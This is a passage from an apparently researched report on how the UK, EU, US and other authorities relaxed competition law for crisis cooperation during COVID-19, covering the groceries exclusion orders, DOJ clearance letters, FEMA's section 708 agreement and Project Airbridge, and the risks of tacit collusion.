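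| Health services in Wales | 21 April 2020 | Contracts between private providers and the Welsh NHS | 29 July 2021 |
| Dairy produce | Made on 30 April 2020 | Finding uses for fresh milk | 1 August 2020 |
| Groceries, second order | 11 January 2021 | Preparing for disruption from COVID-19 and Brexit | 31 March 2021 |
| Health services in England, second order | 2022 | Health services for patients | 31 March 2022 |

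The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2021) describes the earlier orders. The health orders let private hospitals and other providers add to the NHS's capacity under contracts that ran until the end of March 2021. The ferry order was meant to keep a lifeline service running. If passenger numbers collapse and each operator cancels its early sailing, a nurse who lives on an island can't get to work at a mainland hospital. Operators who can talk to each other can make sure at least one early ferry leaves.

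British ministers made an order relaxing the rules for the dairy industry, which had a surplus. According to St John's Chambers (2020), a group of barristers, the government wanted dairy companies to waste less fresh milk and turn it into butter, cheese and skimmed milk powder. The order applied to agreements made from 1 April and expired after three months. The European Commission's Temporary Framework had offered nothing to companies whose markets had collapsed, as dairy's had.

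### What supermarkets could agree on

The groceries order shows how the power worked. Paul Scully, a junior business minister, signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* at 1 p.m. on 27 March. He put it before Parliament at 2.30 p.m., and it came into force the next day, nine days after the government announced the change.

Ministers normally leave at least 21 days between putting such an order before Parliament and bringing it into force. Because of the urgency, the government broke this convention and held no formal consultation, as it explained in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2020).

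The order covered food, drink, toiletries, cleaning products, household goods, pet food and medicines sold without a prescription. It did not cover petrol, clothing, tobacco or toys, among other things. Supermarkets and their suppliers could:

- coordinate limits on how much of a product each shopper could buy;
- share staff or facilities, or bring in workers from other industries;
- coordinate the range of products they supplied, including by simplifying product specifications;
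- share information on daily stocks and shortages;
- share information on the services of logistics companies;
- coordinate help for key workers and for vulnerable or isolated people, such as special shopping hours;
- coordinate opening hours and temporary store closures;
- coordinate supplies to areas especially vulnerable to shortages.

Logistics companies had a shorter list of five activities. They could share staff and tell each other about spare workers, warehouse space and lorries.

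Purchase limits show why the supermarkets wanted to act together. If only one chain limits shoppers to two packets of pasta, people buy two there and drive to another chain for more. That chain's shelves then empty faster, so it has to introduce a limit too. The government later justified a second groceries order by saying that joint limits would probably work better than individual ones.

Several items on the list would normally worry an antitrust lawyer. Two chains in a remote area could apparently agree that one would close its store for a week while the other stayed open, or that each would supply different villages. The United States had no such rule, so the two glove distributors who wanted to divide a state would have needed instructions from FEMA.

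In its letters, DOJ let hog farmers and hair salons cut back only if each business made its own decision, but British supermarkets could jointly decide to limit how much each shopper could buy, stock fewer products and open for fewer hours. Their aim was to spread the available food among more people, not to create a scarcity. Still, these were joint restrictions on sales, and the companies could adopt them without an official setting the limits.

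Scully attached two conditions to the list. The agreement had to aim to prevent or reduce disruption to grocery supplies caused by the coronavirus, and it could not restrict competition beyond the listed activities. For example, a supermarket could not add a promise not to compete in a rival's home town after the pandemic.

### The ban on sharing prices and costs

The exclusion did not cover agreements in which supermarkets or suppliers shared "any information regarding costs or pricing" with each other. The same limit applied to logistics companies. St John's Chambers notes that none of the three orders of late March allowed companies to agree on prices or costs, or to exchange information about them.

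The ban is simple enough for a manager to follow in a hurried phone call. She can tell a rival that her depot has run out of rice but not what she plans to charge for the next delivery. The ban does not remove all the risk, because she can work out from a rival's stock figures alone when it is safe to charge more.

In its memorandum, the department recognised a longer-term risk that companies might learn how their competitors operate and remember it later, but concluded that a disrupted food supply would be much worse. It cited the ban on sharing prices and costs as one way to limit the harm. Scully did not require the supermarkets to restrict access to the stock figures afterwards, whereas the American medical distributors had promised the DOJ that they would do this with their own sensitive data.

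The exclusion had other limits. It applied only to the British ban on agreements, so a company with a dominant position could still break the law by abusing that position. EU law also remained in force for agreements that might affect trade with member states, and a British minister had no power to waive it.

### Notifying the government after the fact

Companies could make an agreement and start work without waiting for permission, but they had to notify the Secretary of State within 14 days. The notification had to name the companies, describe the agreement and the groceries concerned, and give the date. Notification was a condition of the exclusion, so companies that forgot to notify could lose the protection.

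The order also protected agreements made from 1 March, four weeks before it came into force. Asda's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020) shows how much the supermarkets needed this. Asda, one of the largest British chains, wrote on 10 April, a day before the deadline for older agreements. It described four of them:

| Subject | Companies | Started |
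|---|---|---|
| Information on stocks, shortages and logistics | 11, including Tesco, Sainsbury's, Aldi and Lidl | 6 March |
| Help for vulnerable customers | 6 | From 9 March |
| Purchase limits | 5 | 10 March |
| Opening hours | 5 | 23 March |

Five rivals had therefore begun to coordinate purchase limits nine days before the government announced any change in the law and 18 days before the order took effect. The limits were mainly on popular products such as toilet rolls, long-life milk, rice, pasta and soap.

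The government knew about these contacts. The supermarkets shared information in discussions hosted by the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (DEFRA) and the British Retail Consortium, their trade association. Their chief executives also spoke to the environment secretary and the prime minister. But Asda said that some of the work took place in smaller calls and emails, and the order did not require an official to be present for those.

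The agreement on vulnerable customers needed data from the government as well as cooperation between rivals. Officials sent the supermarkets lists of people who needed help, the first of which arrived on 3 April. Each chain compared the lists with its records of online shoppers and loyalty card holders so that it could offer priority delivery slots to customers who appeared in both.

Asda warned that it was sometimes hard to say where one agreement ended and another began. The supermarkets were constantly adjusting their plans and had discussed some joint measures they later abandoned. Asda said it would send further notifications only for activities that were clearly new or differed significantly from those it had already described.

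This limited what the public could learn from the register. Someone who read Asda's notification could learn that five chains had coordinated purchase limits, but not what those limits were. The government also did not put the register online until 21 May, almost eight weeks after the order came into force.

Few companies seem to have used the orders, judging by the register. Its groceries entries are numbered up to at least 18 and its dairy entries up to two, although one entry can cover several agreements, as Asda's did. Large retailers and wholesalers sent the groceries notifications. The last numbered entry from May is Tesco's *Notification under Article 8 of the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus)* (2020), which described cooperation with Asda, Sainsbury's and Iceland to help vulnerable customers.

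### How the orders ended

At first, the Secretary of State could end the groceries exclusion by publishing a notice that serious disruption had passed. He had to give companies at least 28 days to wind down their cooperation. The health, ferry and dairy orders had similar provisions.

A parliamentary committee that checks whether ministers stay within their legal powers objected to this arrangement. The Competition Act let the minister exclude agreements by order, which Parliament can scrutinise. He had given himself the right to set the end date in a notice, a power the Act arguably did not give him. The committee raised doubts about the Welsh health order on 22 May and the dairy order on 5 June.

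The government gave way and changed the four orders still in force so that each would last until ministers revoked it by a further order, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusions)* (2020). Companies would still get at least 28 days' notice. The mistake probably did little practical harm, but it shows a risk of changing the law so quickly. The groceries order had been in force for almost eight weeks when the committee first questioned a provision of this kind.

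The government had expected the first groceries order to last less than a year, and it lasted just over six months. Ministers revoked it on 8 October, after discussions with the supermarkets, when the contracts to supply food to people sheltering at home ended. Asda's notification suggests some of the cooperation had faded much earlier. By 10 April, some retailers were lifting their purchase limits as shoppers calmed down.

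Within three months, ministers brought the exclusion back. They feared that the pandemic and the end of the UK's transition out of the EU might disrupt food supplies at the same time, especially at the ports. The second order covered activities from 17 December 2020 to 31 March 2021, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2020). The order added information about goods passing through ports to the list of permitted subjects, and it now required companies to describe the disruption they were trying to prevent. This time the government involved trade associations in the drafting.

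The government also acknowledged more openly that large retailers might gain an advantage by sharing information that small ones never saw. It answered that small retailers could make and notify agreements too. This was legally true, but a corner shop gains little from the right to share stock figures if no large chain wants to share with it. The European Commission had dealt with the same problem more directly by requiring Medicines for Europe to let any drug manufacturer join.

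### The joint promise of the European authorities

In the EU, national authorities enforce Article 101 alongside the Commission, so a mask maker that worked with rivals in France and Germany also had to worry about what the Commission and both countries' authorities would do.

The European Competition Network, in which the Commission and the 27 national authorities work together, published a joint statement on 23 March 2020, the day before DOJ and the FTC issued theirs. The Irish authority, the CCPC, reproduced it in *COVID-19 European Competition Law joint statement* (2020). The Dutch authority, the ACM, had published a similar statement on 18 March and then helped draft the European one so that each member state would take the same approach, according to its *European competition authorities and oversight during the Coronavirus crisis*.

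The authorities said they would "not actively intervene" against necessary and temporary measures to avoid a shortage. They thought such measures would probably cause no legal problem, because the cooperation either would not restrict competition or would have benefits that most likely outweighed the restriction. Companies that were unsure could ask the Commission or a national authority for informal guidance.

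This reassured companies quickly, but it gave them little detail. The authorities named no permitted activities and did not discuss whether rivals could exchange stock or capacity figures. It is also unclear how much the word "actively" mattered. An authority could perhaps choose not to open an investigation itself but still look into a project if a customer complained. The Commission answered some of these questions 16 days later in its Temporary Framework.

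The authorities also threatened action against companies that used the crisis to form cartels or abuse a dominant position, and mentioned masks and hand sanitiser in particular. They reminded manufacturers that the rules allowed them to set maximum prices for their products. A mask maker could use a maximum price to stop a pharmacy from tripling what it charged, with no need for an agreement between competitors. The CMA gave the same advice two days later but warned that a supposed maximum must not work as a fixed or minimum price.

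The CMA's guidance cited this statement and described the need for cooperation in almost the same words. It then added its five tests and its list of bad conduct.

Competition agencies outside Europe sounded more cautious. The law firm Noerr reported in *All EU competition authorities jointly address application of competition law* (2020) that the International Competition Network, a worldwide group of agencies, urged its members to stay alert to anticompetitive conduct.

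### Promises, clearances and changes in the law

The 2020 measures fall into three groups, depending on who decided that a project was acceptable and whether that decision changed the companies' legal position.

| Type | Examples | What a company had to do | Effect on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to act | The European network's statement; the CMA's five tests | Judge whether its own plan fitted | None |
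| Individual clearance | DOJ's business review letters; the Commission's comfort letters | Describe the project and wait for an answer | None, but the authority had looked at the facts |
| Change in the law | The UK exclusion orders | Fit the listed activities and, in the groceries order, notify within 14 days | The ban did not apply |

A promise not to enforce competition rules can cover problems nobody has foreseen, because the authority states the purpose and lets companies choose the means. The CMA could reassure a ferry company and a mask maker in the same document. But a more general promise makes it more likely that a company and a regulator will disagree about whether a project fits.

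Clearance takes longer but gives the authority a chance to ask for changes, as DOJ probably did with the medical distributors. Neither the CMA nor the minister had that chance with the supermarkets, which started sharing stock information three weeks before there was an order under which they could notify.

British supermarkets waited nine days for a change in the law, only a little longer than the antibody makers waited for DOJ's letter. The order that made the change also covered what the supermarkets had already done. Ministers could move this fast because Parliament had given them the power in 1998. A government without such a power would have needed a new statute.

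The order was also rigid. It fully protected supermarkets from the British ban, but only for the eight activities it listed, however useful another might have been. In Britain, the two glove distributors would probably have gained nothing from the exclusion orders, since medical gloves are not groceries or milk and the health orders concerned contracts with the NHS. They would have had to rely on the CMA's promise.

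## How much legal protection did clearance give?

A company with a DOJ letter could be fairly sure that DOJ would not challenge its project for a year, but it had no such assurance about anyone else. The five medical distributors had hoped for stronger protection under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate in a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. FEMA did not set up such an agreement for pandemics until August 2020.

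### What a DOJ letter left open

Delrahim reminded the distributors that his letter stated only DOJ's current intention. DOJ could therefore change its mind before the year was up. The plasma companies faced a greater risk of this because Delrahim signed their letter on 12 January 2021, eight days before a new president took office. For nearly all of the letter's year, officials who had not written it would decide whether to stand by it.

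A letter also covered only the facts the companies had described, and those could change without their lawyers noticing. If sales managers from two of the distributors compared next month's glove prices on a call, the letter would not cover that conversation, even if the lawyers had promised in good faith that it would not happen.

Only DOJ had made any promise, so the FTC, the states and customers could still sue. A state attorney general can claim triple damages under federal law on behalf of residents who overpaid.

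Private claims can be very large. Suppose the two glove distributors divide a state between them, causing hospitals to overpay by $2 million. If the hospitals win, they can collect triple the overcharge, or $6 million, plus lawyers' fees. They can collect all of it from one distributor, including the share from its rival's sales, and federal law gives that distributor no right to recover anything from the rival. Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, so a hospital that overpaid in April 2020 could have waited until April 2024 to sue, three years after the distributors' letter ran out.

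These limits matter to AI developers, who already face a lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. A legal analysis published by Mondaq warned that private litigants might try to punish AI firms for safety measures even if regulators accept the measures.

### How a letter could help in court

A judge does not have to follow a business review letter but may find it persuasive. According to Mondaq, agency guidance controls only the agency's own decisions, but it can be persuasive in private suits and state cases.

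The more work went into a letter, the more it should persuade a court. The antibody letter contains a real analysis of why companies needed to share capacity figures and which figures they would keep to themselves, so a judge could learn something from it. The distributors' letter is weaker evidence on competition, because Delrahim did not discuss market shares and admitted that the review was less thorough than usual. A court would also decide for itself whether federal supervision made the distributors immune.

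A letter can also make private lawsuits harder to bring. When the government wins an antitrust case at trial, private plaintiffs can use the judgment as initial proof that the defendant broke the law, and many wait for a government case before suing. If DOJ has cleared a project and doesn't change its view, a hospital that wants to sue has to find the evidence and pay for the economists itself.

The published request can help either side in a lawsuit. It shows that the companies had a public purpose and explained it before anyone sued. But a plaintiff can also learn from it who took part, what they planned and which safeguards they promised to follow. If a distributor had broken one of those promises, the hospital's lawyer could have used the request as good evidence against it.

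### How FEMA's voluntary agreement came about

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president consult industry and approve voluntary agreements "to help provide for the national defense". Under the Act, national defense includes preparing for, responding to and recovering from national emergencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains.

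President Trump delegated the power for COVID-19 to the Secretary of Homeland Security in an order of 27 March 2020, and the Secretary delegated it to FEMA's Administrator. The Administrator became the agreement's sponsor, the official responsible for developing it and carrying it out. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes the steps that followed:

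1. FEMA asked the Attorney General, who heads DOJ, for permission to consult companies. The Attorney General consulted the FTC and agreed.
2. On 12 May, FEMA announced a public meeting, which it held on 21 May. It accepted written comments until 5 June and received 34.
3. FEMA drafted the agreement, in consultation with the Attorney General, the FTC's chairman and the health department. The Administrator certified that it was necessary for the national defense.
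4. The Attorney General, again after consulting the FTC's chairman, found that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition or with no agreement at all.
5. On 17 August, FEMA published the text, and the Department of Justice published the Attorney General's finding.
6. FEMA could then invite companies and associations with useful expertise or resources, which joined by signing.

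The fourth step required the Attorney General to consider whether an arrangement that restricted competition less would achieve the same purpose. This is stricter than anything in DOJ's fast-track procedure, where Delrahim only had to conclude that a project was unlikely to harm competition overall before writing a business review letter.

FEMA named no companies in the August text. It promised to give public notice whenever a participant joined or left, and to publish a full list once a year. The trade news site MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, an association of medical device makers, had urged FEMA at the May meeting to include it as a party, and that a FEMA spokesperson said the agency would invite any relevant organisations. Companies could ask to join, but FEMA decided who got in, as it had with Project Airbridge.

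### Plans of action

Companies that signed the agreement still needed a plan of action before they could start sharing out gloves. Each plan was a more detailed document for one product or type of work, such as protective equipment or vaccines. FEMA would propose a plan and invite a smaller group to a subcommittee. The Attorney General then had to make the finding about harm to competition again for that plan, and each company had to sign again.

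A plan could allow extensive coordination between companies. FEMA's list of possible objectives included setting a joint manufacturing strategy, allocating scarce supplies across the country and removing overlaps between companies' distribution networks. The two glove distributors could therefore have divided a state between them if FEMA had put this in a plan and supervised it.

FEMA generally wanted to collect sensitive data from each company itself, then combine the figures and remove names before sharing them. If companies had to see each other's data, FEMA would supervise the exchange closely. Participants could use the data only for the plan and would be asked to delete it when they left. But they also had to keep records of their communications for five years, including any that contained data they had received. This duty took priority over deletion, so companies might not have been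 able to delete much.

Officials from DOJ and the FTC could attend any meeting, review proposed actions and warn the participants about a legal problem. The Attorney General could also change or end the agreement, or remove a company from it.

A FEMA official had to call or approve each meeting in advance, set the agenda and provide a written record. FEMA had to announce open meetings beforehand and, for closed ones, publish a notice within ten days explaining why the public was kept out. This procedure suits a monthly discussion of how many masks the country needs, but it would have been awkward for the distributors, who needed to talk at short notice when a plane was late.

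### The antitrust defence

A participant could use the defence in any civil or criminal antitrust case, including one under state law. It gave much stronger protection than a DOJ letter because it also applied to suits brought by the hospital or the state attorney general.

Clearance gave companies a defence but did not stop anyone from suing them. To use the defence, a company had to prove that it acted while developing or carrying out the agreement or a plan of action, followed section 708 and the related rules, and kept to the agreement's terms. For actions beyond the drafting stage, it also had to show that the agreement or plan covered them. The defence failed if the plaintiff showed that the company had acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

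In 1991, Congress added a condition that companies could not fully control. Under the provision, reproduced by the U.S. House of Representatives, the defence is available only if the president or a designated official "has authorized and actively supervised" the agreement or plan. The inspector general of FEMA's own department criticised the agency's loose supervision of Project Airbridge. If FEMA had supervised a plan of action as loosely, a hospital could have argued that the companies had no defence, even if they had done everything FEMA asked. A sensible participant would have kept its own record of each instruction it received.

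### Seven months to a protective-equipment plan

FEMA published the agreement 97 days after announcing the first public meeting, about five months into the shortage. It had expected to end the Airbridge flights around 30 June, so the agreement's stronger protection came about seven weeks too late for them.

The plans took even longer. On 13 October, FEMA held a virtual meeting, partly open to the public, to discuss activating the first plan. According to the Federal Register (2020), the government's official gazette, FEMA published a plan of action for protective equipment on 8 December, almost seven months after the May announcement.

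FEMA already had a basic procedure in 2020, because its general rules for these agreements date from 1981 (eCFR, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*, 1981). But it still had to go through the whole process while hospitals were short of gloves. DOJ issued letters in the meantime, and for some companies these may have been the only written protection available when the need was greatest.

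### Is the power still in force?

In October 2026, the president can still sponsor a new voluntary agreement. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts section 708, which authorizes these agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) confirms the exemption.

The rest of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap funding bill, would move that date to 11 December. The trade association ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also listed the Act among the laws the bill would extend. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

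A lapse in December could still cause problems for section 708. The Act's definitions, including its broad definition of national defense, are in the part that would expire. Without that definition, a company relying on an agreement for a public health emergency might have to argue about whether the emergency counts as national defense. A pending bill would extend the expiring provisions to 2031 and put more emphasis on public health in the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

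FEMA's own pandemic agreement was due to end on 17 August 2025 unless FEMA extended it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). It is unclear whether FEMA did. If it did not, companies facing a new pandemic would need a new agreement before they could use the defence.

Other departments can use section 708 too. The Department of Energy, for example, has its own rules for voluntary agreements in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under those rules, the president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programmes.

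### Lower damages for joint research and production

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies less protection than a voluntary agreement but requires much less of them. They need no government sponsor or approval. Congress passed the Act for joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993.

The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, never as a per se violation, in both federal and state antitrust cases. This applies whether or not the companies notify anyone.

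Second, companies can limit the damages they might owe by notifying DOJ and the FTC within 90 days after signing a written agreement. Their notice must name the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives, and the government then publishes a notice in the Federal Register. If someone later wins a suit over conduct the notice covers, the companies pay for the actual loss, plus interest and costs, instead of three times the loss. For example, if two mask makers' joint factory led hospitals to overpay by $2 million, the companies would owe about $2 million instead of $6 million. For joint production, this limit applies only if the main factories are in the United States and the companies' owners are American or come from countries whose antitrust laws treat American companies as well as their own.

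The agencies' promise in March 2020 to process these notices faster was therefore useful to companies planning a shared factory, but it did little for distribution projects. The Act generally excludes agreements on marketing, distribution or dividing markets, so it would not have protected the two glove distributors. It also excludes exchanges of price, cost or sales data that the venture does not reasonably need. The antibody makers had a better case for protection because the Act can cover exchanges of production information.

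The Act also generally excludes agreements that restrict what the partners may research outside the venture. Two AI companies could probably use it to build a safety test together, but would have much more trouble using it for a promise to hold back their other research. The law firm Holland & Knight concluded that the Act and other existing safe harbours offer only partial protection for pacing agreements, in which AI developers would jointly slow down their work.

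### The US tools compared with those abroad

In Australia, clearance was an individual decision that also gave protection in court. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator, can authorise a proposed agreement if the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. Neither the ACCC nor a private party can then sue under the competition rules that the authorisation covers. The ACCC normally has six months to decide, but it can grant an interim authorisation while it considers the application. In March 2020, it granted one within days for large supermarket chains.

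| Measure | Who is bound | How long it lasts | How fast it was in 2020–21 | Does it block private claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ business review letter | No court; DOJ states its current intention | One year, with a possible renewal | 5 to 8 days for the five letters with known request dates | No |
| US voluntary agreement | Federal and state courts, if the company proves the defence | Up to five years, with a possible extension | 97 days from the first notice to the agreement, then more time for each plan | Yes, if the defence succeeds |
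| European Commission comfort letter | No court | Until the shortage or event ends | 2 days for Medicines for Europe, 6 for the vaccine event | No |
| UK exclusion order | The CMA and British courts, for the ban on agreements | Until ministers revoke it or it expires | 9 days from announcement to force for groceries | Yes under that ban, but not for abuse of dominance or breaches of EU law |
| Australian authorisation | The ACCC and Australian courts, for the rules it covers | Until the date the ACCC sets, unless it revokes the authorisation earlier | Days for an interim authorisation | Yes, for the conduct it covers |

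Britain and Australia protected supermarkets from private claims almost as quickly as DOJ sent letters that gave companies no such protection. The United States also had a standing power to set aside the ban, so having that power does not by itself explain the speed. British ministers could skip formal consultation before making an order, and the ACCC could seek comments after an interim authorisation had taken effect. FEMA had to hold a public meeting before protection could take effect.

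FEMA could have avoided most of this delay by preparing its agreement before the pandemic. The August text covered future pandemics as well as COVID-19, so if another pandemic had begun in 2023, FEMA could have gone straight to a plan of action. It would still have needed companies willing to sign and the Attorney General's finding for that plan.

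## Did emergency clearance work, and did it do harm?

Clearance let some rivals cooperate with less legal worry, but there is little evidence of how many extra masks or medicines it brought to patients. Project Airbridge has the fullest public record of the cleared projects, and government auditors criticised it sharply, mostly for faults unrelated to antitrust. Evidence that clearance harmed competition is also thin, so critics of clearance have argued largely from economic theory and earlier crises.

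### What Project Airbridge delivered

By 18 June 2020, the planes had brought in 937 million gloves, 113.4 million surgical masks and 50.9 million gowns, according to FEMA. They had carried fewer than 1.5 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. FEMA expected about 249 flights in total, and the last one landed on 30 June.

FEMA spent $237.6 million to fly in about 1.1 billion items, or roughly 22 cents each, according to the trade publication HSToday's account of the inspector general's audit. Flying took about 4 days, compared with about 36 by ship, and a hospital that was running out of gowns in early April could not wait another month. But the flights probably did little to increase what Asian factories produced. If a distributor would otherwise have sent the same gowns by sea, the airlift only made them arrive sooner.

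The inspector general doubted that the distributors needed this help, because they already had large stocks in the United States and FEMA had not properly checked whether they needed flights to stabilise their supplies. The inspector general's audit report concluded that the project appeared to have done little to reduce critical shortages. FEMA disagreed with some of the findings and pointed to disrupted supply chains, rising demand and shortages among hospital staff. The inspector general replied that these problems were real but that the airlift had not dealt with them effectively. Both sides could be partly right, because a distributor can have plenty of gloves and still be short of N95s.

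Officials also exaggerated the project's size. In June, Vice President Mike Pence said the government's partnership with industry had delivered 14 billion gloves and hundreds of millions of masks and gowns. Maloney noted that only about 7 per cent of those supplies had come through Airbridge. In April, Pence had claimed that the project was delivering 22 million masks a day, but the Washington Post put the number at 2.2 million, according to Mother Jones.

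It is also unclear how much of the cargo reached the places that needed it most. CNN (2020) reported in May that half had gone to hotspots, as the distributors' agreement with FEMA required. The inspector general could confirm only 35 per cent. The difference is about 165 million of the 1.1 billion items. Some of these may have reached the right hospitals without records to prove it, but FEMA had defined its requirements too loosely to hold the distributors to them.

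FEMA accepted the audit's two recommendations and agreed to assess the need, costs and alternatives before another partnership of this kind, and to write enforceable agreements. It planned to finish both changes by the end of 2024. In April 2026, 22 of the inspector general's 45 recommendations on FEMA's pandemic funds were still open, according to HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments*. It is unclear whether the Airbridge recommendations were among them.

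### Prices and secrecy

The Los Angeles Times reported that by mid-April 2020 the airlift had saved the companies more than $25 million in shipping costs, and that they did not have to pass the savings on to hospitals. The administration refused to disclose its financial arrangements with the companies, and five of the six distributors would not answer the newspaper's questions. Two House committees asked FEMA for documents on 7 April, and by July it had not sent any. DOJ, which was supposed to oversee the collaboration, did not respond to questions from Mother Jones.

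The distributors did not have to report their prices to FEMA, so it is hard to tell whether hospitals paid too much. High prices would not prove collusion, because the price of gowns rises in a shortage even if sellers don't coordinate. Medline told Maloney's staff that it was losing money on every piece of protective equipment it sold. Without price records, outsiders can't check that claim or the suspicion of profiteering.

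Someone who knows only that several rivals turned down the same supplier cannot tell whether they agreed to do so. For weeks, federal officials pressed the distributors to buy large quantities of protective equipment from BYD, a Chinese maker of electric cars and batteries. Several were reluctant because they thought the price too high. If each decided alone, this was sensible purchasing and may have saved hospitals money. If they had agreed to refuse, they might have faced a claim that they had organised a boycott, though Maloney gives no sign of such an agreement.

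### What the clearance changed

Most of Airbridge's faults would have existed without DOJ's letter. FEMA chose to pay for air freight, selected the distributors, wrote a loose agreement and failed to check the deliveries.

The letter did little to start the airlift either, since the first plane landed the day before the distributors wrote to DOJ and six days before they received an answer. The antibody makers and the British supermarkets had also begun cooperating before they had legal protection. That protection may have helped all of them continue, and perhaps do more.

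For the distributors, clearance probably mattered most for the calls without officials, which a cautious lawyer might otherwise have stopped. It is unclear how often they held such calls or whether any hospital got gloves sooner as a result.

The International Competition Network's *Horizontal Cooperation and Crisis Cartels at times of COVID-19* (2022), a review by the competition authorities themselves, reports results for only one project. In Brazil, six food and drink companies, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Nestlé, wanted to help small shops reopen by offering them discounts, credit and easier payment terms. CADE, the Brazilian authority, approved the plan in May 2020. Each company would set its own offers, and none would share its customer lists.

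The companies later told CADE that they had spent about 370 million reais and given masks and hand gel to around 300,000 small businesses. We can't tell from these self-reported figures how many shops survived because six rivals acted together, or whether each company could have sent out masks on its own.

### Did the companies stop as promised?

It is unclear whether the five American distributors dissolved their collaboration, notified DOJ and locked away sensitive data, as they had promised. They only had to notify DOJ, so they could have done so without a public announcement.

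The projects covered by the European Commission's two comfort letters had stopped by October 2022, and all the British exclusion orders ended. The Brazilian companies extended their project once, by 30 days, after telling CADE in advance. These measures therefore did not legally outlast the crisis, contrary to the critics' fears, although British ministers brought the groceries exclusion back for a few months.

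Information that managers remember is harder to deal with, but the German competition authority found a partial solution. It issued a comfort letter for a framework for restarting production in the car industry and restructuring its suppliers. Anyone who took part in negotiations over a supplier had to stay out of sales negotiations with that supplier for a limited period.

The American distributors had made no such promise. Keeping a manager out of later negotiations stops her from directly using what she remembers, but she can still talk to the colleague who replaces her, and a small company may have no one else to send.

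Neither Maloney nor the International Competition Network mentions an enforcement case or private lawsuit over a cleared project. But Maloney wrote only three months after the distributors' letter, and the network left cartels to a later stage of its work. It is unclear whether anyone sued later. Even if no one did, that would be weak evidence of good behaviour, because buyers often cannot discover a secret agreement.

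The network describes one authority acting against rivals who had not sought clearance. In June 2020, the Competition Authority of Kenya learned that an association of travel agents was advising its members to stop offering customers credit. The association changed its policy after the authority ordered it to stop. The case was easy to detect because the association had made the recommendation to all its members.

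### How cooperation might teach rivals to collude

Rivals that know enough about each other can keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Antitrust law generally cannot punish tacit collusion, so a project that makes it easier could harm customers for years.

After the CMA promised not to act against necessary cooperation, Ormosi and Stephan (2020) warned in *The dangers of allowing greater coordination between competitors during the COVID-19 crisis* that sharing important data would give competitors a new familiarity with each other. They argued that this would make tacit collusion easier even after the authorities restored the normal rules. They added that many cartels began as legitimate exchanges of information, often with a government's encouragement.

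How long the danger lasts probably depends on what the companies learn. Knowing how much rice a rival had in April is of little use to a supermarket by autumn, but knowing how the rival decides when to reorder, or which of its managers is willing to talk privately, may be useful for much longer. The bans on discussing prices did not cover this kind of knowledge.

Ormosi and Stephan also doubted that supermarkets needed to cooperate. Supermarkets with too much of one product could trade it for another. If they outbid each other for scarce goods, the higher prices would encourage suppliers to produce more. A cartel, by contrast, profits from raising prices or restricting supply, which is against the public's interests. Ormosi and Stephan blamed the shortages mainly on panic buying, which retailers and the government had failed to stop.

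But panic buying was partly a coordination problem, since a chain that limited purchases on its own would lose shoppers to rivals. That supports Ormosi and Stephan's diagnosis but weakens their conclusion. The government could have imposed the limits itself, so that the supermarkets didn't need to contact each other, but it would have had to act as quickly as they did.

Schinkel and d'Ailly (2020) made a broader objection in *Corona Crisis Cartels*. They saw little reason to expect that agreements restricting competition would increase the production of protective equipment or make its distribution fairer. Companies have traditionally formed crisis cartels to reduce excess supply, but the problem in 2020 was excess demand. They suggested that the authorities might have been motivated more by their public image than by hope of results. The authorities also risked undermining themselves just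 when they needed their full power to control markets that were consolidating under lockdowns and uneven state aid.

Excess demand also makes older examples less informative, because European governments and companies had mostly argued over agreements to shrink industries with too much capacity. According to Sidley's *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2020), the Commission had once accepted some of these agreements, including one among Dutch brick makers. During the financial crisis, Commissioner Kroes rejected them, warning that "today's softness is tomorrow's nightmare". Her warning applies better to the American hog farmers than to the makers of scarce sedatives.

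### The industry codes of 1933–35

The United States relaxed antitrust law far more during the Great Depression. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, industries wrote "codes of fair competition" that the government could enforce with fines and prison. Supporters blamed the Depression on cut-throat competition and hoped higher prices and wages would revive the economy.

*An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008) reports that the programme produced 765 codes. More than 400 required companies to file their prices and give notice of any change, which let rivals respond before a price cut won many customers. The steel code banned new blast furnaces. Industries submitted over 700 applications in the first six weeks, so officials could not review every provision, and the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

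Companies did collude at first, but the codes broke down in less than a year. Taylor and Klein explain this with a simple condition. A company follows its code as long as

*profit under the code − cost of complying ≥ profit from cheating − expected penalty.*

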